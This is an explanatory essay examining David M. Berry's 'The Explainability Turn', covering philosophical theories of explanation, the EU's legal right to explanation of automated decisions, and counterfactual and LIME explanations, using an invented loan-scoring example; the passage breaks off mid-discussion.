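# David M. Berry's Essay "The Explainability Turn"

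## The essay and the problem it addresses

*The Explainability Turn* (2023) is an essay by David M. Berry on the demand that automated systems account for their decisions. Berry calls this demand explainability. It means that when software refuses someone a loan or a welfare payment, that person should be able to get an explanation. Berry argues that engineers cannot meet the demand alone, because it raises older questions about what an explanation is and who can understand one. He also warns that digital infrastructures weaken the human ability to connect factors into an explanation, which any explanation relies on. In response, he proposes turning explainability into a method of criticism and giving the humanities a part in it.

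David M. Berry became the University of Sussex's first professor of digital humanities in 2016 and co-founded the Sussex Humanities Lab, according to the university's *David M. Berry* profile page. His essay appeared in Digital Humanities Quarterly, a journal published since 2007. In their *Introduction* to a collection in the same issue, Marino and Douglass (2023) quote Kathleen Fitzpatrick's description of the field's two halves, in which some scholars use computers to study traditional humanities subjects and others use humanities methods to study digital objects. Berry's work belongs mostly to the second half.

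"The Explainability Turn" appeared in *Critical Code Studies*, a 2023 issue of Digital Humanities Quarterly. It belongs to a group of articles on tool criticism, which examines how digital tools shape the results and the thinking of the people who use them. The issue takes its name from the practice of reading source code closely for its cultural meaning as well as its function, which is the subject of a separate group of articles. That group includes another article by Berry, in which he reads actual code to trace how programmers build the concept of "toxicity" into layers of software. "The Explainability Turn" contains no code or experiments, and Berry calls its discussion "largely speculative". It has two main parts, one on infrastructures and one on explanation.

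### Black boxes and critical theory

Computer scientists call a model a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Sometimes the owner keeps the model's workings secret. Often the workings would be unreadable even if they were public, because a machine-learning model runs on a very large number of numerical weights set by training on examples, rather than on rules written by a programmer. A reader usually cannot interpret a single weight on its own.

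Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that develops methods for making the outputs of such systems understandable. Some researchers build interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of conditions for granting a loan. Others keep the black-box model and use a separate method to explain its decisions afterward. Such a post-hoc explanation might rank the facts about an applicant that most affected the score.

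DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was an early sponsor of explainable AI (XAI). It drew up an XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an update on the programme, Gunning (2017) listed what a user might want to ask a system: why it did one thing and not another, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Berry quotes the programme's aims but traces the rise of XAI mainly to the debate over the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The dates don't fit this account well, because DARPA drew up its programme the year before the EU adopted the regulation in 2016. Most of Gunning's questions also suit someone who has to work with a machine better than a citizen who wants to contest a refusal.

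Berry approaches the subject through critical theory, the tradition of social philosophy that began at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt between the world wars. Its founders, including Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, argued that modern societies had reduced reason to a tool for calculating means, one that could not be used to judge which ends are worth having. Berry takes the method of immanent critique from this school. A critic using this method compares what a system's makers and defenders claim about it with what it does, rather than judging it by an outside standard.

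Applying this method to explainability, Berry finds a contradiction. Explanations are supposed to let people challenge automated decisions, which presupposes that people can understand and judge those explanations. Berry argues that if the systems are wearing down that ability, people may struggle to understand the explanations and may need further software, such as visualisation tools, to help them. The contradiction, as Berry states it, therefore depends on the essay's claim that these systems weaken people's thinking.

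### From Frankfurt to the journal

Berry worked on the argument for several years. In September and November 2019, Berry was a fellow at the Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften, an institute for advanced study at Goethe University Frankfurt, working with the legal theorist Klaus Günther. The project outline on the Forschungskolleg's *David M. Berry* page already includes the term "understandability", Berry's name for an explainability enriched by the humanities' concern with meaning. It also includes a theme that later faded, that the public has unequal access to cognitive capacities because they are for sale. On 7 November, Berry gave a public lecture, which Normative Orders' *David M. Berry* page lists as "Artificial Intelligence, Explainability and Critical Theory".

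The title first appeared a month later, at a conference at the Centre Pompidou in Paris on 17 and 18 December. The research institute of Bernard Stiegler, the French philosopher of technology from whom Berry takes much of the essay's vocabulary, hosted the conference. According to Internation's *Presentation of the Project*, Stiegler had also started the international group of researchers and artists whose name the conference title echoes. In the notes for his talk, *The Explainability Turn* (2019), Berry says that people expect explanations to show them how things work and so to give them some power over their surroundings. Explanation is therefore tied to justification, and Berry calls this tie the explainability turn.

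Berry used the same definition in *The Explainability Turn* (2020), his abstract for DH2020, the international digital humanities conference. There, explainability becomes a test that a decision system must pass for its use to count as satisfactory, and passing the test legitimates the system. On this view, an explanation benefits the operator as well as the person who receives it. The abstract also gives the digital humanities a role that the Paris talk had not mentioned, which is to provide the expertise people need if they want to challenge an explanation.

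By 2023 Berry had moved the words "I call this the Explainability Turn" to several pages after the sentence that ties explanation to justification, which is still in the published essay. The words now follow a passage that asks how anyone is to represent an algorithmic decision to the person it affects. Berry expects that the answer will often be a simplified model addressed to an assumed reader. It is a little unclear what "this" refers to, but the nearest candidate is the problem of representation. The change matters because the older sense, which concerned justification, is more critical. It directs attention to whom an explanation serves, whereas representing a decision clearly is a task that a good designer might hope to get better at.

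A further talk, in a 2020–2021 speaker series at MIT, shares the title but does not define the "turn". In the abstract (MIT, *The Explainability Turn and Digital Humanities*), Berry describes a widening "explanatory gap" between algorithms and the people who live with their effects. He calls a technological answer "doomed to failure" as long as researchers understand explainability in narrow technical terms. Much of that abstract reappears almost word for word in the abstract of the "toxicity" article, so the talk is a precursor of that article at least as much as of the essay.

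### Tools, bodies and infrastructures

Berry's account of how computation gets into thought starts with the scientist Alfred Lotka's distinction between endosomatic organs, such as claws, which belong to the body, and exosomatic ones, which people make. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen gave the example of a club, which adds to the arm's power without being part of the body. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, extended the idea to reason, observing that people make paper, pens and libraries instead of growing better memories. He thought this made criticism possible, because others can examine and correct a thought only once it exists outside the thinker's head.

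Berry's blog post *Infrasomatization* (2016) adds a third term, infrasomatization (from the Latin *infra*, "below"), for the building of software, data and automation into infrastructures that shape how people think and act. Someone picks up a club for a purpose they already have, whereas a social network is in place before the purpose forms and supplies the units, such as likes and followers, in which its users deal with one another. This challenges Popper's optimistic account, because if the medium in which people set down their thoughts also shapes what they set down, externalised thought is a less secure basis for criticism.

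In the 2016 post, Berry describes infrasomatizations as exosomatizations that have become part of the lived environment, a description that would also fit a public library or a road network. His claim that they are new rests on their scale and fluidity, since software can reconfigure itself while people are using it. Berry concedes in the post that he has no space to work through how earlier media shaped ideas, and the 2023 essay offers little more than a remark on the difference between reading books and searching the web. A fuller comparison would show whether "infrasomatization" names a new kind of thing or a faster version of an old one. The post is more hopeful than the essay, with room for "tactical" infrasomatizations that activists or universities might build for their own ends.

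Cloud computing is the essay's main example of how such infrastructures grow. Amazon built its Web Services for internal use and has sold them to other firms, including competitors, since 2006. Berry puts their annual income at $17.1 billion in 2017. Phones and other devices send the data they collect to large data centres for processing, either on a company's own premises or in the shared cloud. Each customer's activity also generates usage data, which the operator's software uses to adjust when to shift capacity, where to place it and which requests to store for quick reply. This makes the service better and cheaper, which attracts more customers and produces more usage data. Even customers who forbid Amazon to harvest their own data cannot control the data about their usage. Eventually leaving becomes too expensive, and the owner can charge monopoly rent, which is income from controlling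 something others cannot do without.

This account of lock-in is plausible, though Berry gives no figures on switching costs or market shares. Because Microsoft and Google sell rival clouds, "oligopoly", which the essay also uses, is more accurate than "monopoly". A bigger problem is that lock-in alone doesn't explain how people's thinking is affected, since a retailer that overpays for servers can still reason as well as before. Berry makes the connection through incentives, claiming that firms that hold behavioural data profit by predicting what people will do and then nudging them towards it.

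Autocomplete nudges users while they are still forming a thought. Google's search bar displays a likely ending before the user has finished typing, and clicking on it is easier than working out what one meant to ask. Berry's other examples are Gmail's suggested sentences, Apple's prompts to leave for the next appointment, and the long texts generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Berry uses the term "synthetic faculty" for the capacity to bring several considerations together so that a decision becomes possible, and worries that users may never exercise it if a suggestion arrives first.

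The Paris version was more careful at this point. It separated augmentation, which extends what people can do, from automation, which replaces it, and said that digital technologies can "either increase or undermine reasoning capacities" depending on what a person can pay. The 2023 essay keeps the second half of that sentence, about artificial capacities that bypass reason, but drops the condition. Its claim is therefore no longer about inequality but about everyone, and needs more evidence.

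### The evidence on weakened thinking

The essay offers little evidence that digital technology makes people think less well. The most direct evidence is a 2008 magazine article in which the writer Nicholas Carr reported, "I'm not thinking the way I used to think," but this is one man's introspection about the web of the time. Berry also cites the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles on the different styles of thinking that books and searching encourage, but a different style need not be worse.

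Berry also discusses Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to build psychological profiles of voters and said it could influence their behaviour. In Paris, he said that the part such techniques had played in the Trump election and the Brexit referendum remained "to be fully explicated", and the first part of the 2023 essay calls their efficacy "contested". By the end of the second part, however, he writes that the scandal "demonstrated" that diminished human reason is open to persuasion and propaganda, though nothing in between supports this stronger claim. Even if the company had swung both votes, that would show that targeted messages can persuade people, not that people have become worse at explaining things.

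Better evidence has appeared since, on AI assistants in particular. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints and held back answers, and some without AI. During practice, the chat group's grades were 48% higher than those of the students without AI, and the tutoring group's were 127% higher. In the exam that followed, which all the students took without AI, the chat group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had it, while the tutoring version largely removed the harm. This is close to the mechanism Berry describes, in which students get the answer before they have done the thinking. But the experiment measured how well teenagers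 learned new mathematics over a few sessions, and did not test whether adults lose an ability they already have. The tutoring group's results also count against a general verdict on the technology, and support the distinction between augmentation and automation that Berry dropped after Paris.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least weekly and collected 936 examples of real tasks. Workers who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, and workers with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The workers described their own effort at one point in time, so the survey cannot show whether confidence affects critical thinking or the reverse. It also doesn't show a lasting loss of ability, since a person who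 checks less today may still be able to check tomorrow.

Neither study tested whether people who rely on such systems become worse at following an explanation of an automated decision, which Berry's contradiction requires. The essay might work better with a weaker premise, that some people were never able to follow how hundreds of weighted factors produced a credit score. They are no better placed to challenge the score than people who have lost that ability. If this is the difficulty, explanations can fail the people they are meant for even if nobody's reasoning has declined.

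## What counts as an explanation

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a simple formula. Every applicant starts with 30 points, gains one point for each €100 of monthly income and three for each year in their current job, and loses two for each €1,000 of debt. The bank refuses anyone with fewer than 50 points. An applicant earns €2,400 a month, has been in her job for two years and owes €9,000. Her score is 30 + 24 + 6 − 18 = 42. The bank refuses her, and she asks why. (The bank and its formula are invented.)

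In the second part of the essay, Berry asks what would count as an explanation, starting from the best-known account in the philosophy of science. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) divided an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes what happened. The explanans is the set of sentences that account for it, including statements of particular conditions and general laws. Together, these must entail the explanandum, as the premises of a valid argument entail its conclusion. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. This follows from the laws governing how glass and mercury expand and the fact that the heat reaches the glass first.

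| Part | Schema | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | C₁, C₂, … Cₖ | She earns €2,400 a month, has two years in her job and owes €9,000 |
| General laws | L₁, L₂, … Lᵣ | The scoring formula; the bank refuses every score under 50 |
| Explanandum, which follows from the rest | E | The bank refuses her |

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs, have empirical content (someone could test it, at least in principle, by experiment or observation), and be true. The simple loan case meets all four. A letter that reads only "you did not meet our criteria" would fail, because it contains no rule from which the refusal follows.

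Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation to be true. They considered requiring only strong evidence, but then an explanation could be correct one year and stop being correct the next. On their view, if an auditor later found that the bank's stated reason had played no part in the score, the bank would never have explained the refusal, however convincing its letter was. They also held that a full explanation would have allowed someone to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" doesn't meet this requirement, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. "Because of your debts" doesn't meet it either if other people with €9,000 of debt got their loans.

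Berry outlines this account correctly but quotes it carelessly. He presents "exhibit and to clarify in a more rigorous manner" as a description of what explanations do, but Hempel and Oppenheim were describing a later part of their own article. He also misquotes "empirical content" as "empirical context".

Berry's claim that computers and algorithms do not fit easily into derivations from general laws is a more serious problem, because the loan example fits perfectly. Even if the bank replaced its formula with a neural network of a million weights, one could still deduce the score, since the weights and the applicant's data together determine it. The bank's formula can count as a law even though the bank could rewrite it tomorrow. Hempel and Oppenheim accept Galileo's law of falling bodies, which holds only near the earth's surface and which Newton's more general laws explain. The bank's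 formula is local in a similar way, and the text of the program, with some general facts about how computers carry out instructions, explains why it holds. The problem with a million weights is that the applicant cannot read the deduction, even though it is flawless, and none of the four requirements concerns the reader.

### Motives and machine behaviour

Berry writes that causal explanation "can become inadequate in fields concerned with purposive behaviour", and counts digital infrastructures among these fields. Hempel and Oppenheim report that claim about causal explanation as a widely held opinion and then argue against it. But a reader would take it for their own view, because Berry has just set out their account and goes on quoting them.

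Some of Hempel and Oppenheim's contemporaries thought human actions too unique for general laws. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that every physical event is unique too, and that a law needs only events of the same kind to recur. Others pointed out that people's behaviour depends on their past, but so does the behaviour of magnetised iron, and physicists have still found regularities in it. The remaining argument was that purposes require teleological explanation, which refers to a goal rather than a cause, so that the future seems to shape the present. Hempel and Oppenheim answered that the goal may never be reached, and that the action comes from a desire and a belief the person already has, which belong among the conditions in the schema. In their example from 1946, a cotton speculator feared that his holdings were too large, and this fear preceded and caused the sales that started a price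 collapse.

Berry adopts Hempel and Oppenheim's useful warning about teleological explanation. People know purposes from their own experience, so an explanation by purposes feels like understanding even when it predicts nothing. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that it is as easy to imagine a bombed town's morale hardening as collapsing. Explaining a loan refusal by saying "the model was being cautious" has the same fault, because someone could equally have explained an approval by calling the model eager for business. Knowing that the model serves to protect the bank from defaults doesn't help either, since this doesn't imply that the bank will refuse this applicant. If the bank used a trained model, the training would be an ordinary cause of the score, because developers adjusted the weights to fit past loans and those weights then produced the score.

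Berry connects the temptation to speak of motives with "machine behaviour". Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed this field in Nature in 2019, to study machines somewhat as scientists study animals and people. In the passage Berry quotes, they ask how a machine acquired a behaviour. A trading program trained to maximise long-term profit, for example, may learn peculiar short-term strategies from the market's reactions. They also ask what function a behaviour fulfils for particular people, as biologists ask what a trait contributes to reproduction. Berry suspects in a footnote that such descriptions appeal to some developers because they can leave the black box closed. He may be right, but the quoted passage attributes no motives to machines. How a behaviour arose is a causal question, and the question about function concerns the people who benefit. The refused applicant might want to know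 who gains from a formula that rewards long employment.

### One person's case

Berry then turns from general laws to single cases, drawing on Ruben's *Explaining Explanation* (1990). Ruben calls the explanation of a particular event a "singular explanation". He was responding to Friedman's *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), which claimed that science almost always explains laws. Ruben thought this exaggerated, and complained that too many philosophers treated scientific explanation as the whole subject. Anyone can explain that the snow melted because the weather turned warm, without knowing how heat acts on ice. Berry repeats Ruben's complaint almost word for word, without quotation marks, and adds that explanations of algorithmic decisions tend to be singular.

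The applicant is asking about one refusal, but "singular" describes only what she wants explained. The explanation can still use general laws, as Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of the thermometer did, though that was also a single case. The applicant may also need the general rule. If she suspects that the bank would have accepted a man with the same figures, she cannot confirm it from her own case alone. Berry names public unease about bias as a main reason for the demand for explanations, and people can detect bias only by comparing cases.

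Berry addresses the question of who receives the explanation by quoting the philosopher Michael Scriven, who held that the right description fills a gap in a particular person's understanding. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, illustrates Scriven's position with a burst car radiator. The owner left the car outside without antifreeze on a freezing night, and for Scriven that is a complete explanation. The law that water expands when it freezes can justify the explanation if someone doubts it, but isn't part of it. On this view, an applicant who thought that small debts didn't count needs one sentence about debts, while a bank clerk who knows the formula and suspects a typing error needs to see the figures that were entered.

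Scriven was an opponent of Hempel and Oppenheim, though Berry places him beside them as if he were continuing their thought. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel replied to Scriven that a word like "comprehensible" belongs to pragmatics, the study of how people use language in particular situations, and has no place in the logic of explanation. He found Scriven's remarks quite relevant to pragmatics. Ruben agrees with Hempel and holds that information content makes something an explanation, while the audience decides only whether it is a good one. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, is closer to Scriven and argues that an explanation must be able to create understanding in its audience. Friedman complained that philosophers like Scriven were vague about what produces this understanding.

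The dispute has practical consequences. A printout of a million weights and the rules for combining them could count as an explanation on Hempel's and Ruben's accounts, even if it would be a terrible one to send to an applicant. On Scriven's account, it would explain nothing to her. Berry relies on Scriven when he describes explainability as closing a gap in understanding and on Ruben when he describes what the law requires, but he never chooses between them.

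### The letter and the conversation

"Explanation" can mean the act of explaining or its result. Ruben distinguishes the two with a test borrowed from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, based on which questions one can ask about each. One can ask how long an explanatory process took, who gave the explanation and for whose benefit, whereas the questions for an explanatory product include whether anyone knows it and whether it is complicated. The bank's letter contains a product, while a meeting with a loan officer, where the applicant can interrupt and ask what her job has to do with it, is a process.

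Berry thinks the right to explanation that grew out of the EU's data protection regulation mainly concerns the product, so the question becomes what information the bank has to convey. He argues that this pushes designers towards explanations "sufficient to provide legal cover" that they can also present to the person affected. This is a good observation, but Berry doesn't ask what a right to the process would look like.

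Bromberger's work suggests why that would matter. In Salmon's account, people are in a special predicament when they believe a question has a right answer but can't think of any answer that survives their own objections. Bromberger did not know the height of Kilimanjaro, but he could imagine possible answers, so someone could simply tell him. He could not think of an acceptable reason why kettles hum just before the water boils, so someone would have to explain it. If the bank tells the applicant that she scored 42, it has explained nothing, since she could have imagined that number herself. Someone has to talk to her to find out where she is stuck. *A New Dialectical Theory of Explanation* defines a successful explanation as one that transfers understanding from one partner in a dialogue to the other. The theory draws on research into expert systems, an older kind of AI that reasons from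 rules supplied by specialists, so a process view of explanation was available within AI research.

Berry also takes the distinction between full and partial explanations from Ruben. A partial explanation leaves out some of the full one. He expects people will usually get partial explanations of automated decisions, on the assumption that they already know the rest.

Hempel calls an explanation elliptical when it omits only what everyone takes for granted, as when someone says that the butter melted because it was in a hot pan. He calls it partial when it accounts for less than it seems to, even after someone has filled in the obvious. For example, Sigmund Freud once wrote an October date in his September notes, and attributed the slip to his wish that a patient due in October were already there. Hempel says the wish might explain why Freud made some slip that expressed it, but not why he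 made this one. Similarly, suppose the bank writes that the applicant was a "high risk", and that high-risk applicants get a refusal, a smaller loan or a higher rate. The letter explains why she didn't get the terms she wanted, but not why the bank refused her instead of offering a smaller loan or a higher rate.

The gap Berry describes is harmless because the explanation is elliptical, omitting only facts the recipient already knows. But he then warns of explanations that mislead or persuade, a danger that is greatest when the recipient doesn't know those facts. Ruben adds that a rule stated without its exceptions is strictly false. If the bank simplifies its model into a rule that usually holds, the explanation may be easy to read but still fail Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement of truth.

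### Does the demand undermine itself?

Set out in steps, the contradiction that Berry finds in explainability runs as follows:

1. Whoever demands explainability assumes that someone can translate any computation into terms a human can interpret.
2. They also assume that the person who receives the explanation is able to interpret it.
3. Digital infrastructures are weakening that ability.
4. The demand therefore relies on an ability that the systems it is meant to control are taking away.

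Berry calls the assumption about computations "general algorithmic explainability". He describes the outlook behind it as "realistic rationalism", a term from Ursula Renz's book on Spinoza for the view that everything that exists or happens is in principle intelligible.

The demand may not need anything so ambitious. A city can require a fire exit in every theatre without believing that every theatre has one, and those without one stay closed. A bank could likewise have to replace a model whose refusals it cannot explain. Berry describes explanation as a "criterion of adequacy" for automated decisions, which fits this reading. He could reply that banks will not give up profitable models, and that the standard for an explanation will fall to whatever those models can supply. This is a plausible prediction about enforcement, but it doesn't show that the idea of explainability is contradictory.

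The assumption about the recipient looks weak at first, because people can fit an explanation to its audience. The bank in the invented example could write that the applicant's debts took 18 points off her score and that she was 8 points short, which she could follow without special training. If the model is more complicated, someone still has to understand the decision, but that can be a consumer organisation, an expert or a court she turns to.

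A good reply is that public demands do often set the bar at the ordinary person. Berry quotes a list of rights, published by Vox in 2019, that calls for explanations the average person can understand. Delegation also has drawbacks, since the applicant has to suspect that something is wrong before she looks for an expert, and then has to trust the expert instead of the bank. Hempel's division between logic and pragmatics does not remove the difficulty either. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, reads him as apparently accepting that whether someone understands an explanation depends on their beliefs and cognitive abilities. So Berry's argument holds for a right that the applicant has to exercise alone, but is much weaker for one that she can exercise with help.

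The claim that infrastructures weaken people's reasoning lacks evidence, and it also creates a problem for Berry's own argument. He writes that the capacity to notice algorithms at work on one's thoughts is "impaired, if not destroyed". If it were destroyed, nobody could practise the criticism he recommends. He also aims to use explainability to strengthen people's capacity for explanation, so he must mean a partial loss. But then the argument describes people finding explanations harder to follow just as they need more of them. That would be worrying if true, but it would make the demand for explanations harder to meet rather than self-undermining.

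Berry comes closer to contradicting himself when he proposes visualisation software as a remedy. If relying on software weakened people's reasoning, more software could weaken it further, and someone would have to explain the new software too. In a footnote, Berry describes a related problem, "explainability regress", in which people seek explanations of explanations without end. But the regress stops once an explanation is short enough to check by hand, as the applicant can do by adding up her 42 points. Berry's argument is therefore strongest against complex models with software-generated explanations and has very little force against interpretable ones.

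### Understandability

Berry proposes deepening explainability into understandability. He objects that the debate relies on a formal, technical and causal model of explanation borrowed from the sciences. He wants to add approaches that "take account of understanding", which he considers more common in the humanities and social sciences.

This contrast has a long history. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand mental life. To understand an action or a text, in his sense, is to grasp it from within, as the expression of someone's life and purposes. Hans-Georg Gadamer later stressed that interpreters always bring their own history and expectations, and Paul Ricoeur argued that explaining how a text is built can deepen our understanding of it. In English-language philosophy, *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, by the philosopher of history William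 Dray, challenges the claim that a historian's explanation is incomplete until someone has specified the law behind it. Berry cites none of these writers and mentions only, in a footnote, that digital humanists tend to know the discussions about hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation.

The loan example shows what understandability might add. The applicant can know exactly how she got 42 points and still wonder why the bank treats two years in a job as a bad sign, when short contracts are normal in her trade. She may be asking the bank to justify itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Explanation* mentions explaining a decision in order to justify it as an ordinary use of the word "explanation" that models like Hempel's were never intended to cover. Berry ties explainability to justification from the start, so he needs something beyond Hempel and Oppenheim's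 model.

But Dilthey's kind of understanding is directed at minds, and Berry has just warned against reading motives into machines. These positions are consistent only if understandability is about people: the managers who chose the formula, the developers who built it and the borrowers it affects. Berry does not say this explicitly. He also gives no way to tell a sound interpretation from one that merely feels right, which was Hempel and Oppenheim's objection to empathy. He introduces understandability in a single paragraph and writes that he cannot discuss the matter further "due to limitations of time".

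## The right to explanation and the limits of explanations given after the fact

Berry traces the demand for explanations to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate a decision if, for instance, a contract with the person makes that necessary, but the person can then ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" comes from recital 71, not from either article. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation but are not binding.

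Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. They distinguished an account of how a system works in general from the reasons for one person's result, and concluded that the binding articles guaranteed only the first, a limited "right to be informed". Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use their other rights. They also doubted that the two kinds of account are fully separate, since someone who knows the whole rule and their own data can work out their own result, as the applicant with 42 points could.

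Berry calls Wachter's reading "rather narrow" in a footnote, but he mainly argues that, whatever the regulation requires, it has also created "a normative demand for a social right to explanation", meaning that the public now expects one. He blurs this point by using the same phrase, a few lines earlier, for the legal duty itself. His evidence for the expectation is also thin, mostly press articles and the Vox list of rights. An applicant can't enforce a public expectation in court, even if it may embarrass a bank, so it matters a good deal who was right about the law.

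### The law in December 2026

The EU's highest court answered much of the legal question on 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed her meaningful information about the logic involved, and a second court asked the EU court what that meant in practice.

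According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the process would satisfy the Court. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary, treats the judgment as recognising a genuine right to an explanation.

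This supports Berry against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. It also confirms the essay's prediction that the right would not require companies to provide the algorithm or outline its processing steps, and that the hard part would be representing a decision to the person concerned. Following the lawyers Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, Berry left open whether people could claim an explanation of the model as a whole or of their own case. The Court's test comes much closer to explaining the individual case, because the firm must tell the customer how it used her data.

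The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further and puts the right in a binding article. Article 86 gives a person the right to obtain, from the organisation that used an AI system, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The article covers listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It also applies when a human makes the decision based on the system's output, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally does not.

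Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament approved amendments to the Act (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), which took effect on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments give businesses more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Their effect on Article 86 is less clear, because the article is outside the chapter that contains those requirements but depends on that chapter's rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

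The GDPR has not changed yet. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has agreed on its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November.

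The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains an April compromise text that would keep Article 22's prohibition and its exceptions, but add that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's version of the proposal would let companies refuse or charge for people's requests for their own data if those requests do not exclusively serve data protection.

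*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes who this might harm. Six Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose data and meaningful information about some of its automated decisions. Researchers for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed amendments to this case and three others, and concluded that the workers would have found it harder to win. The forecast comes from a trade union body, and the law may still change. If the forecast is correct, people who still have a right to an explanation could lose the easiest way to check it.

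### What companies will supply

Berry worries that companies seeking legal cover will give "good enough" explanations, which meet only the practical need, or persuasive ones, which win the recipient's acceptance. Suppose a bank's model took 5 points off an applicant's score for her debts and 15 for her postcode. A letter that mentions only the debts contains nothing false. She will probably accept it, since most people think it reasonable for a bank to consider debts, and she has no reason to ask about her postcode.

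The Court's requirement that the firm describe what it "actually applied" rules out that letter, but the applicant can't tell from the letter whether the bank has complied. Berry suggests in a footnote that a user might appeal to a higher authority, and the judgment provides for something like this when a company claims the information is a trade secret. The company must then give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

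This also puts a practical stop to the regress in which every explanation needs another. Berry wrote that its limits would be hard to know until someone tested such cases in practice. If a model is too complicated for the applicant to check by hand, the regress can end with an official with the power to inspect the system.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2018 as a way to explain a decision without opening the black box. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan to a woman with an income of €30,000 a year. An employee reruns her application with €31,000, €32,000 and €33,000, and the model still refuses. At €34,000 it approves. The lender can now tell her, without inspecting the model's weights, that she would have got the loan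 with an income of €34,000.

Income isn't the only thing the employee could vary. Suppose she owes €5,000 and has been in her job for three years, and that the model would also approve her with a debt of €3,000 or with four years in the job. Now there are three true counterfactuals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell look for the smallest change, after dividing each change by the amount that the input typically varies among people:

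| Change | Typical variation (invented) | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 more income | €8,000 | 4,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.5 |
| €2,000 less debt | €2,000 | 2,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1 |
| One more year in the job | 4 years | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

By this measure the lender should tell her to wait a year, even if she could pay off €2,000 next week. The smallest change is not always the most useful one, and the three authors recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

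Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that counterfactuals help people to understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Berry objects that this "conveniently avoids" explaining the algorithm and makes the individual responsible for changing the outcome. He is right that counterfactuals leave the algorithm unexplained. One lender might require €34,000 from everybody with an applicant's debts and job history, while another requires €34,000 in her district and €29,000 elsewhere, and both could send her the same letter. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell themselves concede that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system works, and that they do not provide the statistical evidence needed to test for bias.

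The second half is weaker. If the woman earns €36,000 and someone typed the wrong figure, she can see the mistake from the letter and use it to contest the refusal. If the second lender had to tell her that she would have got the loan in another district, the lender would have to justify its decision. Berry's criticism applies to lenders that vary only the things an applicant could change about herself. A rule about which inputs lenders must vary would address much of that criticism.

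The Court of Justice of the EU held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. It treated such counterfactuals as one way of making the procedure intelligible, but the firm still has to describe it.

### A second model to explain the first

Berry's essay does not discuss feature-attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, which are among the best-known ways to produce post-hoc explanations. These methods score how much each input contributed to a result. Both were several years old by 2023, so their absence is a serious gap in an essay about explainability.

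LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and records the black-box model's answer to each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those answers, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour near that applicant but may be wrong for someone else.

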